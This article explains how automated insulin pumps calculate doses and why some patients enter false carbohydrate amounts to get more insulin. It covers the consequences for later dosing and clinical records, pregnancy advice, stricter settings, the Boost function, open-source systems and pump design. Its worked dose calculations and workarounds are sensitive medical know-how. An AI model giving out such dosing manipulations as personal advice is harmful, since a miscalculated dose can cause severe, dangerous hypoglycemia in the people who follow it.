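These patients have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose (sugar) out of the blood. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. If a patient gets too much insulin, glucose falls too low, which can quickly cause confusion and, in severe cases, seizures, unconsciousness or death. The usual goal is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). The share of the day a person spends within those limits is called time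 in range.

### How the pump chooses a dose

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program predicts how it will change, and a pump delivers more or less insulin to bring it toward a target. The Cambridge system, CamAPS FX, adjusts the flow every 8 to 12 minutes (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022, *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm*).

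Insulin keeps working for hours, so the program tracks the insulin on board, which is the amount still active from earlier doses. Insulin also acts too slowly to catch up with a large meal. Commercial systems therefore still need users to enter what they are about to eat for the best results, as Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, explain. A simplified version of the calculation is

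meal dose = carbohydrates / ratio

correction dose = (glucose − target) / sensitivity − insulin on board

The ratio is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and the sensitivity is how far one unit lowers glucose. This version ignores a negative correction. Real pumps differ, and some also reduce the meal dose when they predict low glucose.

Suppose a patient's ratio is 10 g of carbohydrate per unit of insulin, her sensitivity is 40 mg/dL per unit and her target is 100 mg/dL. If her glucose is 180 mg/dL and she is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, she gets 6 units for the meal and 2 as a correction.

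### When the patient is less cautious than the pump

Manufacturers cap how much insulin the program can deliver on its own. This is sensible because nobody can remove insulin from the body once it has been delivered, and without a cap, a faulty sensor reading could cause an overdose. But the caps make the pump slow to respond when someone needs far more insulin than usual, for example during an illness or before a menstrual period.

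Exercise can make patients want either less or more insulin than their pump gives them. In *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults* (2026), Hjortdahl, Årsand and Joakimsen interviewed five active adults in Norway who used Medtronic's MiniMed 780G. Before exercise, users can set a temporary glucose target of 150 mg/dL, which makes the pump hold back insulin. They should do this an hour or two in advance, which doesn't help much when someone decides on the spot to cycle home. Some found the effect too weak and took the pump off, and one wanted to lower the target instead of raising it.

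One participant wanted to be able to order more insulin than the pump allowed, saying "I can take the responsibility", and would even have signed a document saying so. There were only five volunteers, all well educated and with fairly good glucose control, so the study can't show how common this wish is, only that it isn't limited to people who manage their diabetes badly.

Alarms are another source of friction. Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes. Among those with automated pumps, 49 percent got alarms several times a day, compared with 32 percent of those who had only a sensor. The pump users were also more likely to ignore alarms often or always (36 percent against 20). Only 18 percent of the people invited responded, and annoyed users may have been more likely to respond. Still,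 if a manufacturer adds warnings to be safe, users may miss the important ones.

### Entering food that isn't there

Suppose the patient's glucose is 220 two hours after her meal, and 3 units are still active. The correction is (220 − 100) / 40 − 3 = 0, so the pump recommends no more insulin. If its figures are right, she only has to wait. But if she is coming down with a fever, the 3 units may be too weak, and the formula doesn't account for that. She can get 3 more units by falsely entering 30 g of carbohydrate, because this calculation doesn't subtract insulin on board from the meal dose.

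Users call these entries fake carbs or phantom boluses (a bolus is a dose given all at once). She could also switch the pump to manual mode, but then she would lose the automatic cuts in insulin that protect her from low blood sugar. With a false entry, she can override a single dose and keep that protection.

When a driver overrides a car by pressing the accelerator, the car can register that a person has taken over. A patient who makes a false meal entry instead changes the data the pump uses to calculate the dose, and the pump then continues as if the dose were for a real meal.

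### What the false entry does to later decisions

If the pump's figure of 3 units on board was correct, the patient now has 6 active units, enough to lower her glucose by 240 mg/dL when it is only 220. She will have a severe low unless she notices and eats. Honest mistakes also cause severe lows. In a survey reported by Springer Medicine, people most often linked theirs to overestimating an insulin dose or a carbohydrate count (58 percent).

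Even if she was right to want more insulin, the false entry makes the pump's forecast wrong. By her settings, 30 g of carbohydrate should raise glucose by 120 mg/dL, so a program that includes this food in its forecast will predict a level 120 mg/dL too high. It may then keep delivering insulin when it should cut back. Some users want this effect. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* quotes a woman who adds false entries when other changes to her settings aren't enough, because her system then reacts more aggressively. Other programs may respond to the 3 extra units by reducing the background flow, which would cancel part of the extra insulin the patient wanted.

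The record also misleads whoever adjusts the settings later. Suppose she regularly eats 60 g, enters 90 g, receives 9 units and ends up on target. From her record, 10 g per unit looks right, but her true ratio is 60 / 9, or about 6.7 g per unit. If a nurse who doesn't know this enters the real 60 g, the patient will get 6 units and end up about 120 mg/dL too high. If her doctor instead corrects the ratio to 6.7 and the patient keeps entering 90 g, she will get 13.4 units instead of 9. The extra 4.4 units could lower her glucose by about 175 mg/dL.

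Inexact entries aren't always this harmful. In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, young CamAPS FX users spent 69.9 percent of the time in range when they chose from a few meal sizes, almost the same as the 70.7 percent when they counted carbohydrates. Exact counting made more difference on the 780G. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a trial in which adolescents reached 80.3 percent with counting and 73.5 percent with three fixed amounts. But rough estimates can be too high or too low, while false entries always raise the dose.

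The opposite falsehood is common around exercise. Some people eat sugar to prevent a low but don't enter it, because the entry would trigger insulin. The sensor then detects the rise in glucose, and the pump may deliver insulin anyway. This happens partly because many pumps give users no way to report this sugar accurately. The 780G can't record sugar as a treatment for a low, whereas CamAPS FX has an entry for it that triggers no insulin.

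### How common is it?

Nobody appears to have measured how many pump users make false entries. In *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, Nefs (2022) suggests that tricking the pump may be more common than clinicians realize, because many people hesitate to tell them.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from a study of diet. Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Does minimed 780G™ insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?*, compared the carbohydrates that 29 young people entered into their pumps with the food they weighed and wrote down:

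| | Entered into the pump | Recorded in the food diary |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 221 g a day | 185 g a day |
| After 6 months | 230 g a day | 184 g a day |

After six months, participants were entering 25 percent more carbohydrate than they recorded eating. At 10 g per unit of insulin, the difference would amount to 4.6 units a day. Either false entries or snacks missing from the diaries would explain this. The researchers say the two figures agreed before participants switched to automatic mode, which would make missing snacks a less likely explanation. However, the table gives 119 g entered and 187 g eaten before the switch, so it may contain a misprint.

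It is also unclear whether the practice works. TrialX's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System* lists a trial in Athens for 40 habitual users aged 7 to 18, who will make false entries for two weeks and stop for two weeks, in random order. The researchers expect no benefit. They will first set every pump to its strictest target, so the trial will test whether false entries still help once the settings are good. The results will apply less to people whose doctors keep them on cautious settings. The trial was still recruiting in May 2026.

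### Pregnancy

Pregnant women have good reason to want tighter control than most pumps provide, because high glucose raises the baby's risk of complications. Their target range is 63 to 140 mg/dL, less than three quarters as wide as the usual one, and they should spend more than 70 percent of the day in it. Before breakfast, their glucose should be between 70 and 95 mg/dL.

Pregnant patients' insulin needs also keep changing. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* (Resi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) gives typical daily requirements of 0.7 units per kilogram of body weight in the first trimester and 1.0 at full term. For a woman who weighs 70 kg throughout, the daily requirement rises from 49 to 70 units. It drops abruptly after the birth, so a habit of overstating the carbohydrates in every meal to get more insulin quickly becomes dangerous.

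Resi and colleagues wrote their position statement for Italian diabetes specialists. It gives different advice for each system:

| System | Lowest overnight target (mg/dL) | Advice if glucose rises too much after meals |
|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX | 80 | Use the Boost function or a manual correction; don't rely on false entries |
| MiniMed 780G | 100 | Add 10–70% false carbohydrates to the meal entry |
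| DBLG1 | 100 | Have the clinician strengthen the dose for that meal |
| Omnipod 5 | 110 | Turn off the reduction for low glucose; wait 2–3 hours before a manual dose or false entry |
| Control-IQ | 112.5 | Give manual corrections, at most every 2–3 hours; don't rely on false entries |

The advice for the 780G follows from its safe meal bolus feature, which cuts the meal dose when the pump predicts low glucose and which users can't disable. Suppose it cuts a dose by a quarter, so that a woman who eats 60 g of carbohydrate and needs 6 units gets 4.5. If she enters 80 g instead, the pump calculates 8 units and cuts them to the 6 she needs. But if the pump makes no cut the next day, the same entry gives her 2 units too many. At 40 mg/dL per unit, the extra insulin would lower her glucose by 80 mg/dL, more than the width of her target range.

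By this simple arithmetic, changing her ratio from 10 to 7.5 g per unit would give the same dose from an accurate carb entry. Resi and colleagues also recommend an aggressive ratio but say it often isn't enough. If a patient's glucose drops too low a few hours after a meal with an inflated entry, they suggest setting a temporary target to stop the pump's automatic corrections for an hour or two.

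Entering false meals isn't the only way the statement suggests giving a pump false information. For Control-IQ, it suggests using sleep mode around the clock, because the target range is narrower in that mode, and it also allows a false entry at bedtime. Using sleep mode while awake at least leaves the meal record intact.

Resi and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies rest largely on clinical experience, and that no randomized trial has tested inflated meal entries on the 780G. DiabetesNet, a general guide for pump users, advises against entering false carbohydrates to get a larger dose. The practice can be safer for a pregnant woman whose specialist team sees her every week or two than for someone who discovers it alone, because the team knows the entries are false.

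Trials show that automated pumps can help in pregnancy, but not that a lower target is always better. In AiDAPT, a trial of 124 women, those using CamAPS FX spent 68 percent of the time in the pregnancy range, compared with 55 percent under standard care. In CRISTAL, which had 92 participants, the difference was not significant, at 66.5 percent with the 780G and 63.2 percent with standard care. The 780G did significantly better at night (75 percent against 67) and reduced the time spent with low glucose. The night result fits the complaint about meal doses, since patients don't need them while asleep. The 780G also had less room for improvement, because the standard-care group in CRISTAL was already doing better than the one in AiDAPT. Preliminary results from the CIRCUIT trial show a gain of 12.6 percentage points with Control-IQ, even though its target is the highest in the table.

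### Stricter settings

The simplest response is to let patients openly choose a stricter setting. Bassi, Spacco and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*, followed 91 young users who switched to the 780G's strictest glucose target, 100 mg/dL, and its shortest active insulin time, two hours. Active insulin time is how long the program counts a dose as still working. Most users already had the 100 mg/dL target, so the main change was the shorter active insulin time.

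Suppose a patient received 3 units of insulin 90 minutes ago and the pump's program treats insulin as wearing off evenly. With active insulin time set to three hours, the program counts 1.5 units as still active. With two hours, it counts 0.75 and can deliver 0.75 units more. Control-IQ uses five hours, but insulin doesn't wear off two and a half times as fast in a 780G set to two. The setting therefore partly controls how aggressively the pump doses, although its name sounds like a fact about the body. The two-hour setting is also a fiction, but one that the maker recommends and researchers have tested.

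After three months, average time in range had risen from 71.9 to 75.0 percent, a gain of about 44 minutes a day, with no significant increase in low blood sugar. The users also entered fewer carbohydrates in the first month, 187 g a day instead of 197, but the difference was no longer significant after three months. They may have felt less need for false entries, or they may just have eaten less.

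The safety result applies to a selected group. The clinic didn't offer the switch to people who had recently had a severe low or who spent more than 10 percent of their time low. The analysis also left out anyone who had changed the settings back within three months, and some of them might have done so because of lows.

Many European clinicians set higher glucose targets and longer active insulin times than Medtronic recommends because they worry about low blood sugar, especially in children. A patient who enters false carbohydrates to get more insulin may therefore be working around a doctor's decision rather than the pump's design. If so, discussing the settings with the doctor at the next appointment could solve the problem.

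### A button for more insulin

CamAPS FX lets users ask for more insulin without entering a false meal. Its Boost function raises automatic delivery by about 35 percent for a period the user chooses, and it switches off when glucose reaches the target. If the program would have delivered 2 units over the next hour, Boost raises that to 2.7. The program can still reduce that amount if glucose starts to fall quickly, whereas the 3 units from a false meal entry go in at once. Boost also avoids adding a false meal to the patient's record.

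Ware and colleagues compared days with and without Boost for 76 people aged 1 to 80. Their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.2 percent of the time on Boost days and 3.3 percent on other days. It was above 300 mg/dL for more of the time on Boost days (2.4 percent against 1.0), almost certainly because people turned Boost on when their glucose was already very high.

For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether Boost works. The researchers also counted by calendar day, so if someone used Boost at 11 p.m., a low at 1 a.m. counted toward the next day. The result is reassuring about safety, but a trial that randomly made Boost available on some days would be more informative.

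### Systems built by patients

People with diabetes and their families built the first open-source insulin-dosing systems years before companies sold automated ones, connecting their own software to existing pumps and sensors. Anyone can read the code. Lal and colleagues, one of whom works with OpenAPS, note that this program has more adjustable settings than any other system. Users can choose a glucose target as low as 80 mg/dL and change bounds that a commercial pump would fix, so those bounds no longer act as safety limits.

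Studies generally find that these systems improve time in range without causing more lows. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration has cleared one descendant, Tidepool Loop. There is much less evidence from pregnancy. Resi and colleagues cite a series of eight pregnancies managed with Loop, in which the women averaged 78 percent time in range in the third trimester and had no severe lows. These women were unusually motivated and adjusted their own settings, so others might do worse with the same software.

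OpenAPS can also work without meal entries by giving frequent small doses of insulin as soon as glucose starts to rise. In preliminary results from CLOSE-IT, a 12-week randomized trial, people who stopped entering meals spent 66 percent of the time in range, compared with 69 percent for those who continued. That is a small loss in exchange for not having to count carbohydrates, and users have less reason to falsify meals when the pump doesn't need them. Some may still be tempted, though. The woman who used false entries to make her system more aggressive was using AndroidAPS, which runs the OpenAPS program. She could have changed many of its settings instead, but entering a false meal was easier.

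### Which requests should a pump accept?

Designers have more reason to make an insulin pump accept its user's preferences than to make a car accept its driver's preferred speed, because the patient bears most of the consequences of a dose. But low blood sugar while driving endangers other people, and a pregnant woman's choices also affect her baby.

Patients often request more insulin for reasons the pump has no data on, such as an illness, an approaching period or a pregnancy. The pump should accept these as labeled requests that expire. It could eventually learn from them, much as the search robot learned its teammate's priorities, but only if patients label them accurately. Other requests reflect a preference, such as fewer highs at a slightly higher risk of lows. Those seem reasonable within a range that researchers have tested, as long as the patient's record shows few lows.

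The pump should resist a request for more insulin when the patient's glucose is already low or falling fast, or when the patient keeps asking for more while earlier doses are still working. A delivered dose cannot be taken back, and low glucose can cloud the patient's judgment. But the sensor can report a false low, for example when the patient sleeps on it, so the pump should let a finger-prick test overrule the reading.

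Refusing the dose also carries a risk, because many patients keep an insulin pen for emergencies. If the patient with a glucose of 220 injects 3 units by pen, the pump will not record them. Its figure for insulin on board will be wrong, which is more dangerous than a wrong figure for food, and it may add its own correction when the earlier doses wear off. A pump that instead offered her a labeled extra dose could first show her the 3 units already working and the low glucose it predicts. If she still went ahead, the pump would at least have a correct record of her insulin and could cut the background flow as her glucose fell.
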